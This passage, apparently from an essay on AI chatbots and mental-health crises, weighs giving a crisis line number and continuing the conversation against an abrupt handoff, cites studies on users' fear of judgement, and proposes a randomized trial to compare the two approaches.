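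When a chatbot gives someone a crisis line's number, it could also address the fear of being judged. In Shi's experiments, expecting a human to be judgmental was one of the two strongest predictors of choosing the AI, and people who talked to a human found them less judgmental than expected. The chatbot could say what usually happens on a call, or help the person write a first sentence to read out. Shi's participants weren't in crisis, and their listeners had been told to be supportive, so the idea still needs testing with crisis lines.

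The wish for human contact may also make users more willing to accept a referral to a person. In one of the studies by Rubin and colleagues, many people chose to wait for a human reply when an AI could have answered immediately, and some chose to wait just so that a human would read what they had written.

Experts favour having AI encourage users to turn to other people, though mostly outside emergencies. *When AI Gives Advice* (2025), which found that leading LLMs gave better-rated well-being advice than crowdsourced humans, recommends that such advice include connecting with others where appropriate. Shi and colleagues suggest that an AI could encourage users to reach out to people in emotional conversations. Ong likes the approach of ElliQ, a companion robot that prompts older adults to contact their families. These recommendations are reasonable, but they are not evidence that people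 follow the prompts.

On present evidence, giving the crisis number first, in a sentence or two, and then continuing the conversation looks like a better default than an abrupt handoff. The person still reads the number first, which is the main advantage of a handoff. If they don't call, the chatbot can raise it again, ask whether a friend could come over, or tell them to ring the emergency services if the danger becomes immediate. This approach depends on the model handling the rest of the conversation safely, and a developer who can't rely on that has a good reason to keep the conversation short.

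A randomized trial could settle much of this without withholding help from anyone. The chatbot would give every user in crisis a crisis line's number, then randomly either end the conversation or continue it. If each version gave a different extension or text code, the crisis line could count the contacts from each without knowing who made them. The researchers would also need to follow up with people who closed the chat without calling, because they are the most likely to go without help after an abrupt handoff.
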